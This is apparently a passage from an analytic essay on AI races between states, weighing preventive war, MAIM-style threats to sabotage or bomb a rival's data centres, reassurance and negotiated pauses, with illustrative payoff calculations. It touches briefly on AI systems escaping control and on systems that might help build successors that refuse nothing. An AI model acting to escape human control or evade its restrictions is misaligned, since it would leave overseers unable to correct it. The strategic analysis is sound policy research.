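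Bester and Konrad reply that a weak ruler has too little to offer. It can hand over its current revenue, but nobody can enforce a promise to pay more later. Conquest gives the stronger ruler Z minus the weak ruler's revenue, whereas peace gives it at most Z/2 plus that revenue. Negotiations therefore fail if Z/2 is more than twice the weak ruler's revenue. With Z at 14.9 and revenue at 0.8, Z/2 is 7.4 and twice the revenue is only 1.6, so the weak ruler cannot buy peace.

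This reply works only if the weak ruler might recover and stop paying. If B keeps falling further behind, A can repeat its threat every year, and B will have to pay each time. In the earlier example based on Fearon's model, such payments would be worth 9.5 to the rising state, compared with 1.5 from a war.

A war of this kind therefore makes sense only if B would keep weakening until the attack but would probably recover later if A left it alone. A civil war or an economic crisis might put B in that position, but a lasting difference in growth rates would not.

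Submission can also be insincere. Kubo and Tsuda (2026) studied how Islamic states in West Africa responded to European conquest in *Jihad over Centuries*. States with better access to weapons fought and lost, while many that were hopelessly outmatched submitted outwardly. Kubo and Tsuda find that Islamist violence today is concentrated in areas of outward submission rather than where resistance was fiercest. They argue that the intention to resist survived there and that later shocks, such as an inflow of fighters and weapons, turned it into violence. Even if they are right, the violence came generations later. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a loss in a hundred years counts for less than 1 per cent of the same loss today, so the prospect of such a distant revolt could hardly justify a war now.

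A more general reason for fighting, which Powell also gives, is the cost of staying armed. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argue that a state that settles gets a share of what is available today but gives up the chance of a permanent advantage. The rewards of victory compound, because a state that does better than its opponent today will also do better tomorrow. In the extreme case, which Garfinkel and Syropoulos note, the victor eliminates its rival and has nobody left to arm against.

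Caring more about the future can make states more willing to fight. Suppose two equal states together produce 100 a year and each spends 15 on arms. Armed peace leaves each with 35 a year. A war would destroy 40 in its first year, leaving 30 for the winner after arms spending, and the winner would then keep the full 100 in each later year. Without discounting, two years of peace are worth 70 to each state, and a war with even odds is worth 15 + 50 = 65. Over three years, peace is worth 105 and war 115.

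This argument is weakest against a rival that has fallen far behind. Deterring a weak rival takes few arms, so eliminating it saves little. Eliminating a rival saves the most when it is strong enough to be expensive to deter, and A would then have a reason to fight early. A weak B might still be expensive to deter if it could do damage out of proportion to its size, but A would also risk that damage by attacking.

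Fearon's draft paper *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) models the cost of arming in more detail. In each period, two states decide whether to build a unit of arms. Each then sees what the other built and decides whether to attack. Arms accumulate from one period to the next, and peace becomes stable once neither state could gain enough from secretly building one more unit to make an attack worthwhile.

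In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least m times as many arms as the defender. If m is 3, each state builds one unit and stops, because a second unit would give it an advantage of only two to one. If m is 1.5, each state needs three units. A lower m makes attacking easier, so the states need more arms before they are safe.

States can prefer war to paying for the arms needed to keep the peace. In one of Fearon's examples, where arms only improve the odds of winning, two unarmed states build three units of arms each and then live in peace. When he makes an advantage in arms more decisive, peace requires six units each, and the states would rather fight at even odds than pay for them. Bargaining over territory would not prevent this war, because the states would still need expensive arms to protect any agreement.

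Fearon expects a different outcome when one state has gained a large military advantage over the other. The weaker state could then satisfy the stronger one with a transfer, so the result may be coercion without war, though private information or a commitment problem might still prevent a bargain. Fearon's model therefore mostly supports the view that a rival that has fallen far behind would give in.

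### What the weaker side does in the meantime

B can see that it is falling behind, so it may attack before A's best date. Suppose war would reduce B's payoff by 0.2. B's expected payoff from fighting today is then 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. In two years, its chance of winning will have fallen to about 0.2, and its expected payoff from fighting will be about zero. If B believes that A will eventually attack or take everything by threats, B has about two years in which fighting is better than giving in, well short of the 3.8 years that A would like to wait. A can therefore expect to gain 0.28 only if B fails to see what is coming, cannot act on it, or gets enough from the remaining years of peace to prefer waiting.

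B would still be more likely to lose than to win, and many governments in its position would rather hope that their situation improves. Paul (1995) argues that time pressure pushes leaders towards starting a war most strongly when combined with the ability to strike, alliances, and a strategy and doctrine that suit an attack. A declining state without these may accept its position even if a simple comparison of payoffs favours fighting.

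A can also come to fear an early attack. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether a small initial chance of attack could grow into a large one between two rational players because each fears what the other fears. Bester and Konrad's model always has an equilibrium in which war starts immediately, because neither ruler gains by holding back if each expects the other to attack. Bester and Konrad regard this outcome as a coordination failure, which often leaves both rulers worse off than waiting would. But the outcome is harder to dismiss when B really would do better to fight now than later.

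Waiting also gives B time to arm. In Fearon's 2011 model, a state with the upper hand does not delay its attack to get better odds later, because the weaker state would use the time to build up its forces. The stronger state attacks as soon as its chance of winning is above 1/(1 + β), where β is the extra income that victory would bring, net of the cost of war, as a fraction of the state's own income. If β is 0.8, the stronger state attacks at any chance of winning above 56 per cent rather than waiting for 91 per cent.

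In that version both states can build equally fast, so B can always narrow the ratio of forces. In a section he describes as more preliminary than the others, Fearon considers the case where A builds m units for every one B builds. If both build in every period, the ratio stays at m, and A gains nothing by waiting. In the simplest case, with β at 0.8, A attacks at the start if it builds more than 25 per cent faster than B.

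The argument for waiting therefore requires that A's proportional lead keep growing whatever B does. A's past growth is poor evidence for this, since B may have fallen behind while spending little on defence. If B starts to feel threatened, it may shift a much larger share of its economy to arms. Its declining share of total output would then overstate how much easier it was becoming to defeat.

Fearon gives five numerical examples of an arms race between an expansionist state and one that wants no territory, where both can build at the same speed. The chance of war is between 0.2 and 1.6 per cent, because the defender nearly always arms before its rival does. Once both have built a unit, however, the chance of war rises, reaching 46 per cent in one example.

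Peace is also less attractive to a state that has to arm to deter an attack, as Fearon (2018) argues in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*. States can agree to limit their military competition, but not so much that either would then prefer to attack. If B has to spend more each year just to keep its odds from falling, it has another reason to prefer a war now.

Finally, B may look for a deterrent that does not depend on matching A's forces, as the Soviet Union did during the American nuclear monopoly. If B succeeds in raising A's cost of war from 0.5 to 1 or more, A will never have a good date to attack. But if A can see the programme, B's attempt may bring the war forward. Suppose k was 0.1 and A comes to believe B has about a one in three chance of getting a deterrent each year. This raises k to about 0.5 and moves A's best date to attack from 3.8 years away to about one.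 A then has the same motive to attack early as a declining state, even though it is still growing faster than B by every ordinary measure.

Both states would do better with a settlement. If A could guarantee B 0.2 of the prize for good, B would have no reason to fight now, and A would keep 0.8, more than the 0.28 it could expect from waiting and then attacking. But A faces the usual commitment problem, so B has good reason to insist on something A cannot take back. A deterrent of B's own would meet that condition, but A would have to give up the prospect of an easy victory.

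## The case for threatening to disable a rival's AI projects

A state that is falling further behind in AI has little to gain from war or from waiting, but it may still be able to damage the leader's data centres or corrupt its software. If the leader expects such attacks, it may decide not to race for superintelligence, and the weaker state will get what it wants without carrying them out.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

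Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed this form of deterrence, MAIM, in March 2025. They named it after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

Delaney gives two reasons why rivals would fear a bid for AI dominance. First, automated research might widen the leader's lead, which it could use to obstruct other countries' AI work and then build economic and military superiority. Second, the leader could lose control of its system, which might then disempower every state, including the one that built it. Even a sincere promise to use superintelligence responsibly addresses only the first fear, because the leader could still lose control of the system.

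The possible responses range from espionage to covert sabotage to open attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage is relatively easy. Computing power is highly concentrated, and Delaney points out that defending it would take time, effort and money, which might let rivals catch up. Even if China only claimed to have put malicious code into American AI systems, the United States might hesitate to rely on them for military purposes.

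Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that MAIM already describes the situation AI powers are in, because rivals already have these means. They also want governments to make it more stable. Delaney treats these as separate claims, since someone could accept the description and still think it unwise to encourage such threats.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is inexact because a state retaliates with nuclear weapons after an attack, but it has to sabotage an AI project before the project does any harm. The threat is therefore one of preventive attack, and a government that carries it out must first predict what the project would become.

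Iranian attacks in the Gulf have since shown how exposed some data centres are. On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that the strikes caused fires and power cuts, and that a third centre, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, perhaps by a drone that landed nearby. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) notes that such sites are protected against intruders but not against drones and missiles. The attacks support MAIM only modestly, because Iran was already at war and the sites were commercial ones within its reach. A state that bombed a data centre in the United States or China would be starting a conflict with a nuclear power.

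### Delaney's three premises

Delaney divides the prediction that MAIM will occur into three premises. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the state making the threat, though he thinks the same logic applies to any pair of rivals. He estimates the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Delaney's probability | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
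| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% | China's nuclear weapons might still protect it |
| China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | about 60% | China may fear escalation |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% | It may carry on in hardened or dispersed sites |

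He multiplies these to get 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent, and describes the result as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. By his own definitions, that chance should be 42 per cent, the product of the first two probabilities, because the premise about China's attacks already includes the delay. The 25 per cent figure is the chance that the United States also gives way.

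Neither figure covers the outcome in which deterrence works best, where the United States holds back because it expects sabotage and China never has to attack. In that case, the premise about China's attacks would be false. Delaney recognises that the United States might respond this way, but he leaves it out of his calculation.

The premise about China's expectations depends on what China believes as well as on what AI can do. Like Fearon, Delaney doubts that AI could reliably disarm a nuclear power, and he thinks dozens of Chinese warheads might survive an attempt. But China could also underestimate the danger, and a government that does not expect AGI to matter so much has no reason to threaten war over it. Spies can report what a laboratory has built, but predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is much harder. Delaney finds influential people in China more sceptical than their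 American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. CNAS similarly reports that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley.

If China did expect the United States to gain a decisive strategic advantage, it would face an extreme commitment problem, because little could then hold the United States to its promises. As a possible remedy, Delaney considers the United States designing its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block anyone who tried to build a system without that restriction. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. However, the United States would not necessarily benefit from crushing China even if it could, since a confrontation could divert resources from rapid economic growth and forfeit its gains from trade.

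China might also expect to catch up quickly, especially if it could still steal the trained parameters of American models. It would then not need to attack, although with less computing power it might fall behind even with the same models. Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

Whether the United States would back down is just as uncertain. American voters care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI, so Delaney expects large gains from negotiation. But backing down could look weak, and Washington might think the threat was a bluff, because many of China's past "final warnings" had few consequences. The United States could back down more easily if China also limited its AI development, or if American leaders could present a slowdown as a response to their own safety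 concerns.

### Red lines and the timing of an attack

Critics at RAND object in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* that the red lines are unclear, that the threat may not be credible and that states would feel pressure to act early. All three objections concern when in a rival's project a state would have to carry out its threat.

A state that attacks a rival's AI project too early has little evidence that the project is dangerous, but if it waits too long, the rival may already have a decisive advantage. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond. A faster one could surprise China, while a slower one might never give the United States a decisive lead.

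An obvious place to draw the line is where AI systems begin to speed up AI research, but this happens gradually. A state could also expand its computing capacity and training runs in steps too small to provoke a response.

A simple calculation, with illustrative numbers, shows why the kind of attack matters. Suppose China would lose 1 if the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage and 2 in a major war. Let h be the probability that the American project leads to such an advantage if nobody interferes, q the chance that an attack would prevent this, and w the chance that the attack would start a major war. Attacking is then worthwhile if

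qh > 2w.

| Form of attack | q | w | Worthwhile if h is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack | 0.4 | 0.02 | 10% |
| Bombing | 0.8 | 0.3 | 75% |

China would always prefer the cyberattack here, even if it were certain of the danger. It would consider bombing only if a cyberattack was unavailable or had already failed, and it was fairly sure that the project would give the United States a decisive advantage. If better defences reduced bombing's chance of success below 0.6, bombing would never be worthwhile. The calculation also favours attack by assuming that a successful one stops the project for good.

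A state may feel pressure to act early because q may fall while h is still rising. Suppose China puts h at 20 per cent. A cyberattack is worthwhile now, since 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 is greater than 0.04. If China expects stronger American defences to reduce q to 0.1 by next year, an attack then will be worthwhile only if h has risen above 40 per cent. China may therefore attack now on weak evidence rather than wait to learn more.

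Delaney presents several answers to the objections, some from Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to critics. One is that an ambiguous threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. The analogy is only partly convincing, because both sides can usually tell when an aircraft has crossed a border, while two governments may disagree about whether an AI project has reached any dangerous stage.

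A state can also reveal its red lines as it escalates. China would start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, leaving time for talks before anything worse happened. This would make the threat more believable than words alone, but a covert attack works as a warning only if the victim recognises it and knows who is responsible. The early attacks would also give the leading state a reason to improve its defences.

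Delaney also mentions the objection that bombing a rival's civilian AI projects is far outside accepted conduct between states. Defenders of MAIM can answer that strategic thinking changes quickly, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

States may also find sabotage too attractive. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium when the United States and China play its game only once. To illustrate with invented payoffs, suppose each state gets 3 a year if neither sabotages the other and 2 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and its victim gets 1. Each state then gains 1 by sabotaging, whatever the other does.

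Repeating the game can make restraint the better choice. If both states value next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's, permanent restraint is worth 30 to each, while a state that sabotages first and provokes endless sabotage in return gets 4 + 18 = 22. Sabotage becomes the better choice again if the race has more than about a 44 per cent chance of ending each year and the states' earlier actions don't affect their payoffs after it ends. The example also assumes that each state can tell when the other has sabotaged it.

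### What CNAS recommends for the United States

*Superpowers and AGI*, written by Jacob Stokes for CNAS, considers what the United States might do if it were falling behind. Stokes does not judge whether or when AGI will arrive, but assumes a world in which it exists or is imminent. He divides the competition into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. He warns that these phases might blur if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival.

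Besides the exercise on intervening against a Chinese AGI project, Stokes wants the United States to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. He also wants it to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first, and to create diplomatic channels with allies and China and put AGI on the agenda. He thinks the prospects for such talks improved after American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026.

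Stokes lists physical infiltration and cyberattack among the options for a state that has fallen behind. He suggests that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. In a passage cited in *Съветник на Обама*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, he argues that states already tolerate cyberattacks to some extent as falling short of war. That tolerance may not extend to an attack on a project a government considers vital to its survival. Delaney warns that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack on it may seem more aggressive than the attacker intended.

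Stokes puts missiles and bombs last, as the most dangerous option and the one with the greatest risk of escalation. He says bombing would cross a threshold the United States and China have not crossed. American agencies would have to weigh the risk of a general war before choosing to bomb.

Several news outlets reported this planning as a proposal for war. TechRadar presents bombing as Stokes's advice in its headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, opens by describing his idea as "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". Both quote the same words about trying to sabotage the leading state's systems, but Wilkins writes that the United States "could" do this and TechRadar that it "should". Both also say Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, though he declines to predict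 it. He actually recommends an exercise, which might well lead officials to conclude that no strike would be worth the risk.

The accounts are right that he wants Washington to take the military option seriously. He includes strikes before China has AGI among the possibilities, and he wants agencies to start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such strikes. These preparations make a threat more credible even if nobody intends to carry it out. But the kind of deterrence Hendrycks and his co-authors propose would also require China to know which activities would bring an attack and to believe that it could avoid one by stopping them.

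An opinion piece in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, said that talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism. It cited CNAS's ties to American officials and warned that such ideas could become policy. It argued that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. The piece called for open international cooperation on AI but did not mention that Stokes also recommends talks with China.

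It also quoted Stokes's remark about working "backwards from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy from the start. In that remark, he was comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which officials had to understand before they could make sensible policy about them.

One newspaper column describes the possible strikes as an extreme form of American technological containment, not as a danger China could avoid by slowing down. A single column cannot establish what the Chinese government thinks, but if Chinese leaders took the same view, a threat might encourage them to hide and protect their projects instead of limiting them.

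### Using the threat to enforce a pause

In *Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes using the threat of sabotage to enforce a negotiated pause in AI development. An agreement could make red lines less uncertain. For example, if it limited the computing power that each side could use for training, exceeding the limit would be a clear violation. A state that had stopped its own project could also argue more convincingly that sabotaging a rival's project was self-defence. Delaney expects the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own.

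The threat deters a state only if its rival can detect a violation in time and stop it. Suppose that keeping to the pause is worth 1 to the state, breaking out successfully is worth 2, and a failed attempt is worth 0.5. If x is the chance that the rival both detects and stops an attempt, trying to break out is worth 2 − 1.5x on average, so the state will keep to the pause only if x is above two thirds. If sabotage stops 80 per cent of the attempts that the rival detects, the rival has to detect more than 83 per cent of attempts. If sabotage stops only 60 per cent, even perfect detection is not enough.

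False alarms would also be dangerous. If monitoring had a 5 per cent chance each year of falsely indicating a violation, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be about 40 per cent. Each side would therefore need milder responses to try first, such as demanding an inspection or announcing that it would resume its own work. Delaney thinks sound verification could make a cooperative arrangement stable. Without it, each state would fear that the other was cheating and feel pressure to break out first.

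Even a pause that could last might not be worth the risk of war. Delaney thinks this depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much worse a future shared with China would be than one dominated by the United States, and how much the extra time would help researchers solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

To put numbers on his comparison, suppose that a well-aligned future is worth 1 under American dominance and 0.7 if shared, and that nuclear war and failed alignment are both worth zero. Suppose also that threats would lead to a shared future and a slowdown that raises the chance of solving alignment from 50 to 80 per cent. If e is the chance that threats end in nuclear war, they are worth making when (1 − e) × 0.8 × 0.7 > 0.5, or when e is below about 11 per cent. If the chance of solving alignment without a slowdown were only 20 per cent, a risk of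 up to about 64 per cent would be acceptable. People who agree about the danger of war can therefore reach opposite conclusions about MAIM if they disagree about how hard alignment is.

The choice also affects how countries should protect their data centres. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want remote sites, so an attack would kill fewer people, and should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so rivals could see what was happening and would not have to resort to bombs. Opponents should want hardened, dispersed sites. Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, favour greater resilience and do not try to restrict the pace of AI progress.

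Leaving a project open to foreign spies would be hard to reconcile with another part of the strategy that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose, keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors. A terrorist group could exploit the same weakness to steal a system, and it would have no data centres of its own for a state to threaten.

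## The case for not attacking at all

If a state threatens sabotage and its rival ignores the threat, the state has to carry it out or lose credibility. A state can avoid this choice by deciding not to attack and reducing its reasons to attack instead. It can protect its nuclear forces and data centres, reassure its rival, or agree with its rival to slow down. These measures require spending or limit its freedom of action, so the argument for restraint depends partly on how rarely an attack would bring a better result.

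### How likely an attack over AGI is

Burdette and Demelash first circulated their analysis in 2025 as a working paper on preventive war. The version that RAND published, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, covers preventive attacks in general, some of which might not lead to war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its four variables, which are in short:

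- what the expected shift in power would look like, for instance how large, sudden and lasting it would be
- how well each available form of prevention would work
- how much each would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger

An unfavourable answer to any one of these questions can be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose a government attacks only if it believes that AGI will shift power decisively, that an attack would prevent this, that it could bear the consequences and that conflict will come anyway. If it has an even chance of holding each belief, independently of the others, the chance that it holds all four is only about 6 per cent. In practice the beliefs tend to go together, because a government that expects AGI to decide everything will also expect the worst from a hostile rival that has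 it. That makes the chance of holding all four higher, though still below 50 per cent.

Burdette and Demelash apply their framework to three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

The condition used earlier for bombing, qh > 2w, suggests a reason. Suppose q, the attack's chance of success, is 0.8. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has never seen AGI in use, so it may put h, the chance that the rival's project would do the harm it fears, at only 0.3. It will attack only if w, the chance of a major war, is below 12 per cent. A state that already has AGI knows what a second one could do, so its h may be 0.9. Losing a monopoly is less frightening than facing a rival's, so that loss counts as 0.5 instead of 1. This state will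 attack if w is below 18 per cent. Its AGI may also have made a major war less likely or less damaging.

If this is right, the state most tempted to attack is the one in least danger, and its decision to hold back matters most. Clark points out that this also creates a dilemma for anyone advising governments, because officials who understand how powerful AI might become can prepare for it but are also more likely to consider an attack. Clark expects less danger if AI spreads slowly through the economy and armed forces, since a state that is behind would then think it had time to catch up.

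Preventive war is also only one of the ways AI might lead to fighting. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, an article by Burdette and three colleagues summarised in a RAND newsletter, lists preventive war alongside a more familiar danger, that a state with new military or economic advantages sees an opportunity for aggression. Refraining from preventive attack does not address that danger.

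### What retaliation does to the calculation

A nuclear second-strike force is one that can survive an attack and still devastate the attacker. Suppose disarming the rival is worth 1 to the attacker, and retaliation would cost it D. If x is the chance that no weapon survives, the attack is worthwhile only if

x > D/(1 + D).

If retaliation would do the attacker 20 times as much harm as a successful attack would do it good, the chance of preventing retaliation has to be above 95 per cent for the attack to be worthwhile. This is very hard to achieve against a large force. If the rival has 300 warheads and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is about 5 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, the attacker's chance of missing any given warhead would have to be no more than about one in 6,000.

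Nuclear weapons also give a declining state less to fear from peace. In the example based on Fearon's model, B attacked because A would later leave it only 5 per cent of the prize each year. If B's nuclear weapons made it too dangerous for A to push B below 20 per cent, B would get 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 from accepting A's offer, compared with 2 from a war. B would prefer peace with any guaranteed share above about 11 per cent. A government worried about its rival's AI may therefore gain more from protecting its submarines and command systems than from attacking data centres.

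Analysts disagree about whether AI could undermine this protection. Patell and Guest cite Coates, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani, for the view that a state could escape disastrous retaliation only if many demanding technical conditions held at once. Coates concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not give a state a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest name Hendrycks and colleagues and Leopold Aschenbrenner among those who think it might. An older RAND paper covered by Army Technology suggested that AI could disrupt the basis of nuclear deterrence by 2040 and encourage people to take significant risks.

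In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives the most specific reasons to doubt a disarming strike. An attacker could never test one under real conditions. The defender could meanwhile add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its control systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb.

One objection to the warhead example above is that it treats each weapon as a separate problem. An AI system might find one flaw in the command network that would let the attacker disable the whole force, and then the number of warheads would hardly matter. But even a 90 per cent chance of success would fall short of the 95 per cent the attacker needs, and the attacker would have little reason to trust its estimate without a realistic test. This seems to strengthen Fearon's argument, at least when the defender keeps changing its arrangements.

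Retaliation is a much weaker argument against sabotage. Suppose a cyberattack on a rival's AI project would gain the attacker 0.1. With D at 20, a chance of nuclear retaliation above 0.5 per cent would deter it. But few governments would start a nuclear war over a corrupted training run, and the victim might not know whom to blame. Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, says a central challenge is making threats of punishment credible against limited or deniable attacks. He says states can also avert such attacks by making success look unlikely or by making peace more attractive.

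### How a leading state could reassure its rival

Patell and Guest focus on making peace more attractive. They ask how the United States, as it approaches a decisive strategic advantage, could persuade its adversaries that it would not use that advantage to threaten their survival. They call such use "trampling" and forgoing it "restraint". They see restraint as serving American interests rather than as a favour to China or Russia, because a preventive war would do the United States great harm even if it won. They note that the United States sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability at the expense of its ability to win a nuclear war.

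They model the problem as a game. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A first sends a signal, such as a promise or an expensive gesture. B then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side would lose c. If B holds back, A obtains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it against B. An aggressive A would gain V from using it, a restrained A would gain nothing, and B would lose more than c.

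Patell and Guest examine four kinds of costly signal. For illustration, let V be 10 and c be 3.

| Kind of cost | When A pays | Example | Does it restrain an aggressive A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge | Yes, if the damage is at least 10 |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | No |
| Instalments | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a foreign base | No |
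| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets held by a third party | Yes, if it would forfeit at least 10 |

Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive state has more to gain from peace than a restrained one. A restrained A would give up as much as 3 to avoid a war. An aggressive A would give up as much as 13, because avoiding war would also preserve its chance to gain 10. B therefore learns nothing from seeing A make such a sacrifice.

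A can instead tie its hands by accepting a penalty for breaking its promise. If the penalty is large enough, even an aggressive A will keep the promise, so B does not need to know which type it faces. A promise could reveal A's type only in the special case where an aggressive A would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused, and the penalty would then have to be at least 13.

But A's growth shrinks the penalty for breaking its promise, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A government that breaks its word normally has to answer to voters and other states. American voters, however, might not punish leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary if doing so had benefited the United States, and foreign governments could do little to a country that had outgrown them all. Material penalties may also lose their force, since assets worth 5 per cent of national income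 today would be worth only 0.5 per cent if AI multiplied that income by ten.

Intentions can also change, which is called the type shift problem. Officials leave office, and those who remain may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. Suppose B would lose 3 by attacking (c = 3) and 10 if A trampled it. B would then tolerate up to a 30 per cent risk of being trampled. If each American election had a 10 per cent chance of bringing in a government that would trample B, the risk would be about 27 per cent after three elections and 34 per cent after four. Because the risk eventually exceeds 30 per cent, B might attack even if it believed the current government was sincere.

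No single measure solves both problems, so Patell and Guest propose combining several. Regular diplomacy can renew a promise as governments change. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their systems should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand a say before any first strike. Current law requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days, but past administrations have argued that air strikes in Libya and Syria did not need congressional approval.

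New legislation would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

Patell and Guest also discuss more speculative devices. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. It could build weapons that work only after an enemy attack, or that switch themselves off in foreign airspace. It could also arrange for some of its military systems to shut down automatically if it struck first. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept such limits today. An aggressive state with powerful AI might also be able to recapture its chips, but it would have to do so as it attacked its rival,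 before the host could destroy them.

Making AI systems that refuse to help with trampling is no easier. Developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably, and even a system that refused might help build a successor that would not refuse, or make scientific discoveries that others turn into weapons.

### Why an uncertain rival needs less reassurance

So far we have assumed that B knows A will gain a decisive advantage. Real governments would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one and whether it would use it to dominate them. The risk they face is the product of these three probabilities, so doubts about the technology lower the risk even for a government that distrusts American intentions.

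With the figures above, if B were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, it would hold back only if it put the chance of American aggression below 30 per cent. Suppose instead that B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will get it. Even if B were sure that aggression would follow, the total risk would be only 30 per cent, so B would hold back if it had any confidence in American restraint. It would need even less confidence if it expected to catch up within a few years, because the promise would only have to last until then.

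This is the most convincing part of Patell and Guest's argument, but the doubts that help the United States may disappear as AI improves, and reassurance can make them disappear sooner. For example, changing the rules for secret weapons programmes to cover AI might reveal that AI weapons are on the way. If a reform lowered B's estimate of the chance of American aggression from 60 to 50 per cent but raised its estimate of the chance of a decisive advantage from 40 to 60 per cent, the total risk would rise from 24 to 30 per cent. Patell and Guest expect the benefits to outweigh this risk, since new oversight rules are weak evidence that anyone is close to a decisive advantage.

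Staying silent might not hide much anyway. Delaney expects China to follow technical developments inside American AI projects, because American security probably isn't good enough to prevent it. Chinese analysts could then check some American assurances against their spies' reports, but spies can't find out what a future president will want.

### Restraint without trust

A state may prefer a policy that works even if its rival does not believe it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but he doubts that they trust each other enough for promises alone to keep the peace. He therefore also recommends better intelligence, continued investment in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience, which includes both dispersed, well-defended data centres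 and a society that can cope with AI-enabled cyberattacks and disease outbreaks.

Mazarr argues that MAIM misunderstands the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first. MAIM relies instead on a standing threat to strike first. He also thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. That objection is strong against a bombing campaign but weaker against covert sabotage, which Delaney says China would try first.

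His proposal depends heavily on his expectation that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that neither state ever gains a comprehensive advantage over the other. The more immediate danger would then be terrorists or AI systems that escape control, and bombing a rival would not remove it. Fearon likewise worries less about war between great powers than about AI helping small groups acquire weapons of mass destruction.

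However, gradual progress does not guarantee peace, as Krainin's model of slow power shifts showed. Mazarr recommends that neither country let itself fall far behind. But a state cannot always avoid this, and if both try, the race continues.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a policy meant to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the AI race. They recommend making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Unlike Patell and Guest's measures, their strategy does not require an adversary to believe any promise.

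Stronger defences would make an attack on the United States less rewarding, but an adversary might attack before they were ready. Weapons meant for defence can usually also be used for attack, so Chinese leaders might think that AI-enabled missile defences, for example, were preparation for a disarming strike. Even a country that could protect itself would therefore benefit from giving its rivals some reassurance.

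### When a pause is in a state's own interest

If the main danger is that someone loses control of superintelligence, a state may want to slow down even if it doesn't trust its rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard who each choose to race or to pause for safety. A state that wins the race safely gets 1, and the other gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner chose to race, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, in which case both states lose C.

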